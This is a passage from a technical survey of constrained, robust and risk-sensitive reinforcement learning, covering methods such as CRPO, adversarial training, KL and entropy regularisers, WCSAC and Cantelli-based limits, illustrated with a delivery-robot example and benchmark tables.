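Xu, Liang and Lan removed the multiplier in CRPO (2021). The algorithm estimates the cost in each iteration. If the estimate is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy only to increase the return. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost. The robot would move towards Fast until it slightly exceeded 50%, move back, and then stay near the limit. Past violations do not accumulate, so they cannot push it to the other extreme. But the step size determines how far it moves from the limit, and a noisy cost estimate can still make it move in the wrong direction.

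### The final policy and the average policy

CRPO's guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those the algorithm produced while it was within the tolerance. Many guarantees for primal-dual methods similarly cover the average over training but not the last policy. Suppose the robot's policy alternates equally between "always Fast" and "always Slow". Its average reward of 8 and average cost of 1 are optimal, but whichever policy the firm installs will either exceed the budget or underuse it. The firm could store every policy and pick one at random for each trip, but this is impractical with large networks.

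Theorists have therefore sought guarantees for the final policy. Ding and colleagues obtained one in 2023 for problems with a known model, by adding regularisers to both sides of the Lagrangian. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, extend this to agents that must explore an unknown environment with many states. They reward the policy for randomness (entropy), with a weight τ, and shrink the multiplier a little in each update:

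λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum.

The shrinkage adds damping, as the proportional term does in a PID controller. It also leaves the cost slightly above the budget, because the update stops when J_c − d = τλ. With τ = 0.01, the robot settles at p = 0.51 and an expected cost of 1.02. A smaller τ reduces this excess but also weakens the damping. Designers could instead set the budget to 0.98 if they had a good estimate of λ.

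For small problems with a finite table of states, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes that the theory requires for an error of ε from about 1/ε¹⁴ to about 1/ε⁶. Halving the error now multiplies the requirement by 64 rather than 16,384, though the number of episodes is still far from practical. For large problems, the method requires designers to fix the policy's features in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own. The analysis also assumes that some policy satisfies every limit by some margin. In a test on an artificial problem, the regularised method converged, while the unregularised one kept oscillating. The guarantee has not yet been shown to hold for networks like those in Safety Gym.

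### Limits at every step

All these algorithms limit an average, but some hazards require a limit at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm, which a single excess of torque can permanently damage, and a drone that must stay within a range of altitudes. The condition is then c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at every step t, with certainty. An ordinary Markov decision process can express this by sending the agent, as soon as it breaks the limit, to a failure state that has a heavy penalty and no way out.

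Another approach is a safety filter, a separate program that replaces dangerous actions just before the robot carries them out. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that the filter and the policy can work against each other. A policy that has learned nothing about safety keeps steering the robot towards the boundary of the safe region, the filter keeps correcting it, and the robot's movements become jerky.

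They build safety into the critic instead. Each state has a safety margin, which is negative in states of failure. A first critic learns the smallest margin that the agent can expect from now on. A second critic learns the value of the task, but the first one caps it. Leaving discounting aside,

Q(s, a) = min{ r(s, a) + V(s′), Q_safe(s, a) }.

In a Lagrangian, enough reward can compensate for any cost. In this method, reward above the cap adds no value, so an action with a poor margin has a low value however high its reward. Both critics also account for an adversary that disturbs the robot's movements.

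Rao and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states, training converges to policies that maximise return while remaining safe at all times. With neural networks on simulated control tasks, they report near-zero violations after training, which is weaker than the theorem, as one would expect from an approximation. Chance events also pose a problem, because the equation for the safety critic averages over possible next states. Suppose a safe trip on the Fast route has a margin of 1 and an accident a margin of −1. The average is 0.96, so the route counts as safe despite the accidents. If the adversary controls the accident instead, the margin is −1 and Fast is ruled out. The designers have to decide which disturbances to treat as chance and which to assign to the adversary, and for rare accidents that decision determines whether the route counts as safe.

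### Safety while learning

OpenAI said it hoped Safety Gym would help lead to self-driving cars that learn to avoid accidents without having them. None of the algorithms in the benchmark comes close, because they still need to experience accidents to learn about them, as Geibel and Wysotzki's did. A training run for the point robot lasts 10 million steps, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 throughout would still take 250,000 unsafe steps.

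The benchmark therefore records the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost, and the two can differ greatly. TRPO with a multiplier ended with 2% of PPO's excess cost, but its average cost during training was 27% of PPO's. A firm that trains its robots in a simulator needs to worry only about the final policy, but one whose robots learn among people must also count every collision during training. CPO's aim of keeping each successive policy within the limit was right for the second case, even though the algorithm fell short of it.

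Achiam, Stooke, Tran, Rao and their colleagues all ran their experiments in simulation, where collisions do no harm and an agent can practise for millions of steps. Their results are evidence about how well each algorithm controls the cost in the environment where it trained.

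## From 2017: adversaries in training, and regularisers that act like them

A robot policy that stays within its cost limit in a simulator may exceed it in the real world if the simulator left out wet floors or dirty lenses. The robust Bellman equation allows for such differences, but nobody can solve it exactly for a task that needs a large neural network. Since 2017, some researchers have trained a second network as an adversary, while others have replaced the adversary with a regulariser that has the same, or nearly the same, effect on the policy.

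### An opponent in the simulator

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to control a simulated robot while an adversary learned to disturb it. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The two train in turns, starting with the agent, and each is held fixed while the other trains. The designers do not have to write down an uncertainty set, but they still define one implicitly by choosing how strongly the adversary can push.

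*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to false observations. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the most harmful way to misreport states is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the false observation it gives the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

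Alternating training may fail to settle. Suppose again that a pipe leaks near one of two Fast corridors, with an accident probability of 0.05 in the wet one and 0.01 in the dry one, and that each unit of cost subtracts 1 from the reward. The agent learns to take the dry corridor, which is worth 9. The adversary then learns to move the leak there, which cuts the value to 5, and the agent switches corridors. If both sides train to completion each time, they can repeat this forever, and the agent never learns to choose a corridor by coin toss, which would guarantee a value of 7. The primal-dual loop oscillates for a similar reason.

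Adversarial training also needs extra episodes that include the disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, object that it adds components and settings to tune. Success against a learned adversary shows only that the agent can withstand that adversary. If the adversary was poorly trained, the agent will look more robust than it is.

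### A penalty on sensitivity to observations

Zhang and colleagues avoided these costs in 2020 with a regulariser. For each state in a batch, it measures how much the policy could change if the observation were slightly wrong:

Ω_obs(π) = E_s[ max over s̃ within ε of s of D( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) ) ].

In the theory, D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. It is 0 when the policies agree and 1 when they have no action in common. Implementations usually replace it with a KL divergence.

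Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that rates the floor from 0 (dry) to 1 (wet), with an error of up to 0.05. If the robot takes Fast whenever the reading is below 0.5 and Slow otherwise, an error can reverse its choice at readings near 0.5, where the distance between its action distributions with and without the error is 1. If the probability of Fast instead falls evenly from 1 at a reading of 0.25 to 0 at 0.75, the same error changes it by at most 0.1. However, the robot then still takes Fast a tenth of the time at a reading of 0.7. A policy that ignored the sensor would have no penalty, so the weight on Ω_obs must be small enough that the policy still uses the sensor.

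Zhang and colleagues estimate the maximum over s̃ using convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs for every input within ε. These limits are wider than necessary, so the penalty overestimates the maximum. The program computes them from the states it already has, without an adversary or extra episodes.

The penalty is justified by a bound on how much return the agent can lose. Write J(π_wc) for the return when the worst adversary falsifies the observations. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound as

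J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ M · E_s[ D(π, π_wc) ], with M = 2 max|r| / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the losses over time, and the other arises because a wrong action also leads to different states later. Andam and colleagues found that the 2020 version left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the correction only raises M from 19,802 to 20,000.

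The size of M matters more. With these numbers, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the loss cannot exceed 200, and the bound is informative only when the average distance is below 0.01. The bound is a good reason to penalise the distance, but it gives little help in choosing the weight.

### Uncertain rewards as a regulariser

For some uncertainty sets, a regulariser reproduces the effect of the adversary exactly. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved this first for errors in the reward. Take a single state with nominal rewards r₀(a), and let the true rewards be r₀(a) + Δ(a), where the errors Δ come from a set R. The worst expected reward of a policy π is

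min_{Δ∈R} Σ_a π(a) [ r₀(a) + Δ(a) ] = Σ_a π(a) r₀(a) − max_{Δ∈R} Σ_a [ −π(a) ] Δ(a).

The last term is the support function of R, evaluated at −π. In general, the support function σ_R(y) is the largest value that Σ_a y(a)Δ(a) can take for any Δ in R. Since it depends only on the set and the policy, it is a regulariser:

Ω(π) = σ_R(−π).

The regulariser Ω is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, the same argument applies in each state, and errors in the reward do not change how the agent moves between states. The robust return is therefore the ordinary discounted sum with r₀ − Ω in place of r₀, and finding the best policy takes about as much computation as it would without an adversary.

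If R is a ball of radius κ, so that the squared errors add up to at most κ², the support function is

Ω(π) = κ ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √( Σ_a π(a)² ).

This penalty is largest for a policy that always takes the same action and smallest for one that chooses all actions with equal probability. For the robot, the objective is 6 + 4p − κ√(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is again the probability of Fast. Up to κ = 4, the best policy is "always Fast". At κ = 5, the best policy takes Fast 84% of the time. The adversary's best reply lowers the reward of Fast by 4.92 and that of Slow by 0.92, which leaves both at 5.08. Against "always Fast", the adversary would use its whole allowance to lower the reward of Fast to 5, so the mixture's worst-case reward is 0.08 higher.

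The shape of the set matters as much as its size. If each of the two rewards can be wrong by up to κ independently, the adversary lowers both by κ. The penalty is then κ for every policy, so the robot's choice does not change.

Derman and colleagues derive the gradient of the robust return when reward errors lie within a ball. Computing it requires only episodes from the nominal model, a practical advantage over adversarial training, which must also simulate the disturbances.

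### Uncertain transitions add the value function

An error in the transition model does change where the agent goes, and the damage depends on how good or bad the other destinations are. If ΔP is the error in the transition probabilities, the adversary can change the value of state s by

γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ ΔP(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Taking the worst case over ΔP again gives a support function, but now it contains V. With a ball of radius κ_r for the rewards and one of radius κ_P for the transitions in each state, the regulariser is

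Ω_V(π) = ‖π(·|s)‖ ( κ_r + γ κ_P ‖V‖ ), where ‖V‖ = √( Σ_s V(s)² ).

Derman and colleagues call the result a twice regularised Markov decision process, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. The algorithm updates V as in ordinary dynamic programming but subtracts the penalty Ω_V in each state, so it evaluates one formula instead of minimising over models.

Using the regulariser can be much faster than solving the minimisation. On a 5 by 5 grid, evaluating a fixed policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the regulariser and 54.8 seconds with the minimisation, and the last two gave the same values. But much of that gap arises because the minimisation used a general optimisation program at every step. For intervals and KL balls, the shortcuts from before 2013 are far quicker.

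Derman and colleagues added learning algorithms in 2023. Their version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, changes its target from the usual r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) to

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − κ_r − γ κ_P ‖V‖.

On a 10 by 10 grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting a rock, the regularised method learned a good route within 4 seconds, while robust Q-learning took more than 2 minutes. In three small control tasks with neural networks, one learning step took about 0.8 milliseconds with the regularised method, 7.5 with the robust method and 0.25 with the ordinary one. When the researchers then changed physical properties such as gravity, the regularised agents generally performed about as well as the robust ones and better than the ordinary ones.

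Why they did is unclear. The radii were the same for every state and action, so the formula subtracts the same amount from every target. This lowers all the values together without changing the ranking of actions, except in tasks that end, where it acts as a small penalty for each extra step. Such a penalty has no obvious connection with gravity, and each result averages only five training runs.

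This penalty is uniform because the ball includes "models" whose probabilities do not sum to 1. If every state had the same value, an error in the transition probabilities would do no harm as long as they still summed to 1, yet ‖V‖ would still be large. Kumar and colleagues removed the impossible models in 2022. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that this gives less conservative policies but takes more computation.

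The convergence guarantee also requires the radius κ_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√|S|), which is about 0.001 for γ = 0.99 and 100 states. Derman and colleagues call the meaning of a second condition unclear, but it requires κ_P to be no greater than the smallest nominal probability of any next state. On a map where the robot can move only to neighbouring cells, that probability is zero, so the conditions allow no uncertainty about transitions.

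### What a KL penalty protects against

Designers usually choose a regulariser for reasons other than robustness, such as better exploration or more stable training, so any robustness is a by-product. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain and colleagues (2021) showed that regularising the occupancy measure with a convex function amounts to planning against an adversary that chooses rewards from some set. Derman and colleagues object that this result leaves the connection with ordinary policy regularisers unclear and does not lead to a Bellman equation.

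Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the set for the KL divergence and related measures. For a single decision, the adversary may lower the reward of each action by D(a), as long as

Σ_a π_ref(a) e^(D(a)/β) ≤ 1.

A negative D(a) is a rise in reward. To find the adversary's best reply to a policy π, put a multiplier on this condition and set the derivative for each action to zero. This makes π_ref(a) e^(D(a)/β) proportional to π(a), and since both must sum to 1,

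D(a) = β log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ).

The expected reduction Σ_a π(a) D(a) equals β times the KL divergence of π from π_ref, so an agent that maximises reward minus β KL solves a robust problem against this adversary. If the true reward lies in the set, the policy earns at least the value of the regularised objective.

Now take β = 1 and a reference policy that takes Fast 10% of the time. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales:

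π(Fast) = 0.1 e^10 / (0.1 e^10 + 0.9 e^6) = 0.858.

The adversary's reply lowers the reward of Fast by log(0.858/0.1) = 2.15 and raises that of Slow by 1.85, so both end up at 7.85. The two must be equal if the policy is optimal, because otherwise the agent would gain by taking the better route more often. Ortega and Lee described the agent's indifference between such options in 2014 for single decisions. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps, and use it in a grid world to certify that a learned policy is optimal.

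The value of the regularised objective is also 7.85, but the robot's mean cost is 0.858 × 2 = 1.72, well above the budget of 1. The penalty for straying from a cautious policy has made the robot somewhat more cautious, but the penalty does not depend on the budget.

The guarantee of 7.85 does not cover accidents either. If each unit of cost again subtracts 1 from the reward, the known accidents make Fast worth 8 instead of 10. This shift is outside the set, because with D(Slow) = 0 the condition becomes 0.1 e^(D(Fast)) + 0.9 ≤ 1, which allows no reduction for Fast. The adversary may make Fast worse only if it makes Slow better. With the known accidents, the policy earns 7.72 on average, a little less than the guarantee. If the accident probability is really 0.05, it earns 5.14.

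Any caution the robot shows comes from the reference policy. If the reference took Fast on 90% of trips, the robot would take it on 99.8% with the same β. Raising β has more effect when the reference is cautious, and with the original one, β = 1.82 happens to meet the budget exactly. But like any fixed penalty, this one is right only for these rewards. If Fast earned 14 instead of 10, the robot would take it on 90% of trips.

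### Sets that move with the policy

Derman and colleagues describe the same KL penalty with a different set of reward changes. Each action has its own range, and its reward can fall by at most β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). For the policy above, the reward for Fast may fall by up to 2.15, while the reward for Slow must rise by at least 1.85. The worst case is the same as in Brekelmans and colleagues' set, but the ranges depend on the policy. They change during training, so nobody can list in advance the errors that the finished policy will withstand. Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger and, for a single decision, does not depend on the policy. Derman and colleagues warn that planning against the larger set may give overly cautious results when the solver is only approximate.

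Eysenbach and Levine studied entropy, the most common regulariser, which rewards the agent for acting randomly. In their leading example, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found one route, and when the experimenters put an obstacle on the table, the puck almost always hit it. The agent trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

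They prove that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to a robust problem with uncertain rewards, in which the set again depends on the policy. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many, provided that the average change over the states the agent visits is not too large. For changed transitions they prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return. To use it, designers have to train on a pessimistic reward, which for an episode of T steps is

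(1/T) log r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state given s and a.

The logarithm makes large rewards count for less. The second term favours actions with unpredictable results, on the grounds that an adversary can exploit them less easily. For the delivery robot, it gives Fast a bonus of about 0.1 because Fast sometimes ends in an accident. The protected set grows with the policy's entropy, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that the agent is robust only when the weight on entropy is fairly large. Derman and colleagues call this link between entropy and robustness weak, and add that the analysis treats errors in reward and transitions separately, although they may occur together.

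Eysenbach and Levine also state that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, mostly because the two papers treat a constant differently. The KL divergence from a uniform policy equals a constant minus the entropy. If we drop the constant, the condition for β = 1 becomes Σ_a e^(D(a)) ≤ 1. With two actions and no change in reward, the left side is 2, so the set excludes the original reward. Keeping the constant gives each term a weight of ½, which makes the left side 1 and puts the original reward in the set.

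The equivalence also holds in the other direction. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question? (2019)* shows that, for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward for which entropy-regularised training returns a policy that is optimal in the worst case. This direction is less useful because that reward is log π*(a|s), where π* is the robust policy, so computing the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

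Entropy regularisation helps the delivery robot only slightly. With a weight of 1, the robot takes Fast 98.2% of the time. Trying many routes helps when an obstacle may block any of them. Here the danger is on one known route, so random choice helps only by sending the robot the other way.

### A regulariser and a limit together

The KL penalty and the cost budget can appear in the same problem:

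maximise J_r(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

With β = 1, d = 1 and the cautious reference policy, the limit lowers the probability of Fast, p, from 85.8% to 50%. At this optimum, a small change in p does not improve the Lagrangian. As p increases, reward rises at a rate of 4 and cost at a rate of 2, while the penalty at p = ½ rises at a rate of log 9 = 2.20. The multiplier therefore satisfies 4 − 2.20 = 2λ, which gives λ = 0.90.

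| Problem | Share of Fast | Mean reward | Mean cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no limit | 100% | 10 | 2 | none |
| KL penalty only | 85.8% | 9.43 | 1.72 | none |
| Limit only | 50% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| KL penalty and limit | 50% | 8 | 1 | 0.90 |

The multiplier on cost, λ, is lower with the penalty because the reference policy already discourages Fast. The penalty also breaks the tie that occurs in the plain Lagrangian, where all policies are equally good at λ = 2. With the penalty, the half-and-half policy is the only best response at λ = 0.90, so an algorithm that finds the right λ also finds the right policy. Tran and colleagues used an entropy term for a similar purpose. Language model training combines a KL penalty with limits in much the same way.

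### Learning the weight from a limit on the loss

The objective "return minus weight times penalty" has the form of a Lagrangian in which the multiplier never changes. Andam and colleagues apply this observation to the penalty on false observations. Researchers usually try several weights and keep the best. Andam and colleagues instead ask the designers how much return they are willing to lose under attack, and let training set the weight:

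maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ Δ_max.

They set Δ_max to a fraction of the current return, such as 20%, and adjust the weight as the primal-dual loop adjusts λ.

Measuring the true worst-case loss would require an optimal adversary after every update, so they put an upper bound in its place. The batch comes from the previous policy π_k, which adds a second term:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ M E_s[ D(π, π_wc) ] + 2M E_s[ D(π, π_k) ].

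In practice they drop the second term, because keeping it would make the updates too cautious, and rely on PPO to keep successive policies close. They prove that the loss can then exceed Δ_max by at most the dropped term, but with M in the tens of thousands, the excess can be very large. They also estimate the largest reward from the current batch, rescale the gradients of return and penalty to the same length, and cap the multiplier.

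If the agent earns about the same reward at every step and γ is 0.99, the bound falls below a 20% tolerance only when the average distance D is under 0.001. If the policy's D stays above that, the multiplier rises to its cap and stays there, so the weight is again fixed at a value the designers chose.

The experiments used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Walker2d, a two-legged walker; and Hopper, which has one leg. Each agent trained for 2 million steps. For every method and task, the researchers then trained 2,328 attackers to falsify the observations. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers. The attackers covered three kinds of attack with many different settings, and each ran for 1,000 episodes. The evaluation alone took about 33,000 hours of processor time. The table gives the lowest return for the observation penalty across the three kinds of attack,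 and the standard deviation between episodes.

| Task | Fixed weight, no attack | Fixed weight, lowest | Learned weight, no attack | Learned weight, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 ± 92 | 4,983 | 4,802 ± 93 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 ± 2,097 | 5,763 | 3,866 ± 1,335 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 ± 917 | 2,276 | 1,074 ± 717 |

The learned weight was much better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper it was slightly worse under attack, and its return without an attack was more than a third lower. The spreads for Walker2d and Hopper are so large that some episodes must have gone far worse than the averages suggest. The averages are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so they omit the results that matter to anyone worried about rare failures.

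All the figures are optimistic because of how the researchers selected agents. For each method, they trained agents with many settings, kept those with a high return without attacks, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and reported the best of the rest against the full set of attackers. A designer who trains only one agent should therefore expect worse results. Selecting first by return without attacks may also have favoured fixed weights that were too small, which could explain part of the collapse on Walker2d.

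The tolerance also did not work as a limit. Andam and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 50%, and the best value differed from task to task. Under the worst attack, the reported HalfCheetah agent, with a tolerance of 50%, lost about 4% of its return. The Walker2d agent, with 10%, lost 33%, and the Hopper agent, with 20%, lost 53%. The comparison is rough, since the constraint applies to discounted return and the table covers whole episodes. But designers cannot rely on a 10% tolerance to keep the loss to 10%, and have to tune the tolerance much as they used to tune the weight.

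Andam and colleagues also tested two other penalties. Radial trains the policy on a pessimistic version of its action probabilities, in which good actions are as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as a false observation could make them. WocaR-RL trains a critic to estimate the worst-case return and favours actions to which the critic assigns high values. For each method, the paper derives a bound on the loss that also contains the observation penalty, which would explain why earlier researchers had found that combining the method with that penalty helps. On Walker2d, adding the observation penalty with a fixed weight raised Radial's lowest return from 543 to 3,977 and WocaR-RL's from 185 to 4,444.

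The learned weight has a less clear advantage over these combinations. The constrained version of Radial beat the fixed combination on Walker2d (4,644 against 3,977) and Hopper (1,487 against 1,054) but lost on HalfCheetah (3,728 against 4,614). The method closest to WocaR-RL, which requires worst-case return to improve with every update, was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah, level on Hopper and far behind on Walker2d (1,603 against 4,444).

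## From 2020: learned risk estimators inside the constraint

Since 2020, researchers have trained critics to predict the probability of failure or the average of the worst costs, and have constrained that prediction instead of the mean cost. Training then enforces a limit on the predicted risk. Whether the real risk stays within that limit depends on the kind of errors the critic makes and whether the policy learns to exploit them.

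### Critics that predict failure

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a critic to predict whether an action will lead to a failure state:

Q_fail(s, a) = E[ 1 if s′ is a failure state, otherwise γ Q_fail(s′, a′) ].

In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki had learned a similar probability for each state. The critic also takes the action as input, so the agent can reject an action before taking it. The critic first learns from failures in a setting where they do little harm. The agent then learns a new task, choosing only among actions whose predicted failure probability is below a threshold. Discounting makes distant failures look less likely than they are. With γ = 0.99, a failure certain to happen in 100 steps is assigned a probability of about 0.37.

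Such a critic can be badly wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues therefore trained it to overestimate risk. An extra term in the training objective raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose, relative to actions already in the data, so the critic rates an unfamiliar action as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe. If the predicted risk exceeds the threshold, the agent draws another action, as McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues explain in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

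Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, object that this method accounts for errors in the critic but not for randomness in the environment. The method also treats safety as binary, whereas their critic predicts the distribution of the total cost.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

The first version of their algorithm appeared in *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), which begins with a small example. An agent makes two decisions. Each time, it can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each decision is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2.

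Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic extends soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards random behaviour and reuses experience from earlier policies. One network predicts the mean future cost Q_c, as usual, and a second predicts its variance V_c. Both learn from one step at a time. If C′ is the cost that remains after the next step, the total is c + γC′, and its variance is

V_c(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q_c(s′, a′)] + γ² E[ V_c(s′, a′) + Q_c(s′, a′)² ] − Q_c(s, a)².

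The algorithm then treats the cost as normally distributed (Gaussian), which gives a simple formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(s, a) ≈ Q_c(s, a) + (φ(z_α)/α) √V_c(s, a).

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z_α is the point with probability α below it. At α = 0.05, the multiplier φ(z_α)/α is 2.06. The policy maximises predicted reward minus λ times this estimate, plus an entropy bonus. The paper calls λ the safety weight, and it rises while the estimate exceeds the budget.

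The algorithm applies the cost limit from every state in the stored experience, whereas Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues applied theirs once, from the start of the episode. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember its accumulated cost, but after an accident it can incur cost up to the full limit again. The designers set the limit on undiscounted cost, so it must be converted to match the critic's discounted estimates. Yang and colleagues do this by assuming that cost accrues evenly over an episode, though they acknowledge that in real episodes it does not. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5.

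In the 2021 experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near one hazardous area, with a cost limit of 15. Yang and colleagues evaluated each method on 300 episodes:

| Limit on | Mean cost | Mean of the worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

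The agent with a limit on mean cost satisfied it, but nearly all its cost fell in a tenth of the episodes, which were far worse than those of the unconstrained agent. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth stayed just within the limit, but return was much lower. The figures come from only three training runs per method. A limit at α = 0.9 should act much like a limit on the mean, so the wide gap between those two rows suggests that chance affected the results.

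### Quantiles in place of a bell curve

The 2022 version adds a critic that assumes no particular shape for the cost distribution. Given a state, an action and a fraction τ, this network predicts the cost that a share τ of outcomes will not exceed. For τ = 0.95, training penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where 95% of outcomes lie below it. Averaging the predictions for random values of τ between 1 − α and 1 gives the CVaR. On the Fast route, the correct prediction is 0 up to τ = 0.98 and 100 beyond it, so the average from 0.95 to 1 is 40, the true value.

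Yang and colleagues compared the two critics in a game about spies. A spy who takes more risk on a mission gathers more information but also leaves more traces, which count as the cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, and the total cost is approximately normally distributed. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions retire early, so the total costs form two clusters. Both critics kept the cost within the limit in the first version. In the second, the Gaussian critic did so only when α was at least 0.7, and its violations grew as α shrank. The quantile critic stayed within the limit at every α, but became more over-cautious as α shrank.

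They then ran both on Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25:

| Critic | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
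| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic kept costs within the limits, and in CarButton at α = 0.5 the agent's return was 3% of the unconstrained return. The normal distribution cannot fully explain the other critic's failure, because at α = 1 the variance drops out of the formula, leaving only the mean, and the real mean cost was still far above 25 in both tasks. Yang and colleagues found that λ had quickly settled at a small value, apparently because the critic's estimates made an unsafe policy look safe.

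### Four estimates for the Fast route

The delivery robot shows how much the choice of estimator matters even when every estimator has perfect data. On the Fast route the mean cost is 2 and the variance is 0.02 × 100² − 2² = 196, so the standard deviation is 14. At α = 0.05:

- VaR is 0, because 98% of trips cost nothing.
- The Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 2 + 2.06 × 14 ≈ 31.
- The true CVaR is 40.
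- Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of about 63 on VaR.

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²) for x > 0.

Setting the right side to α and solving for x shows that VaR is at most μ + σ √(1/α − 1). Here the bound is 2 + 14 × √19 ≈ 63.

If the robot takes Fast with probability p, the mean is 2p, the variance is 200p − 4p² and the true CVaR is 40p. We can compare the estimators by the largest p that each allows.

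| Estimator | Value for Fast | Share of Fast under a limit of 35 | Share of Fast under a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian CVaR | 31 | 100% | 11% |
| True CVaR | 40 | 88% | 25% |
| Cantelli bound | 63 | 31% | 3% |

VaR never restricts the robot, while the Cantelli bound makes it give up most of the extra reward. The Gaussian formula is too permissive under the looser limit and too strict under the tighter one. As p falls, the true CVaR falls in proportion, but the standard deviation falls only with the square root of p. The formula therefore overestimates the risk when p is below about 58% and underestimates it above that, so a fixed safety margin cannot correct the error.

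The error also depends on α. At α = 0.01, the true CVaR of the Fast route is 100, but the Gaussian formula gives 39. If the accident costs 10,000 and is a hundred times rarer, the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is still 40, but the Gaussian formula gives 294 and Cantelli gives 618. Estimates based on variance therefore rise when the accident becomes rarer and more severe, even though CVaR at this level stays the same, provided the accident is in the data.

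### A limit built on Cantelli's inequality

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* turns the last of these estimates into an algorithm, Canary. It requires μ + σ √(1/α − 1) ≤ d, which guarantees that the cost exceeds d with probability at most α. No guarantee based only on the mean and variance can be tighter. Any policy that satisfies this constraint also has a CVaR of at most d, because the left-hand side is the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance can have.

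Canary extends CPO, whose cost prediction is a sum of per-step terms. Variance requires the average of C², which is not such a sum, so the paper rewrites it as one. If y_t is the cost accumulated before step t, then

C² = Σ_t γ^t ( γ^t c_t² + 2 y_t c_t ).

For costs of 3 and then 4 without discounting, this is 9 + (16 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 49, the square of the total cost, 7. The agent's state has to include y_t, as it did for CVaR over an episode.

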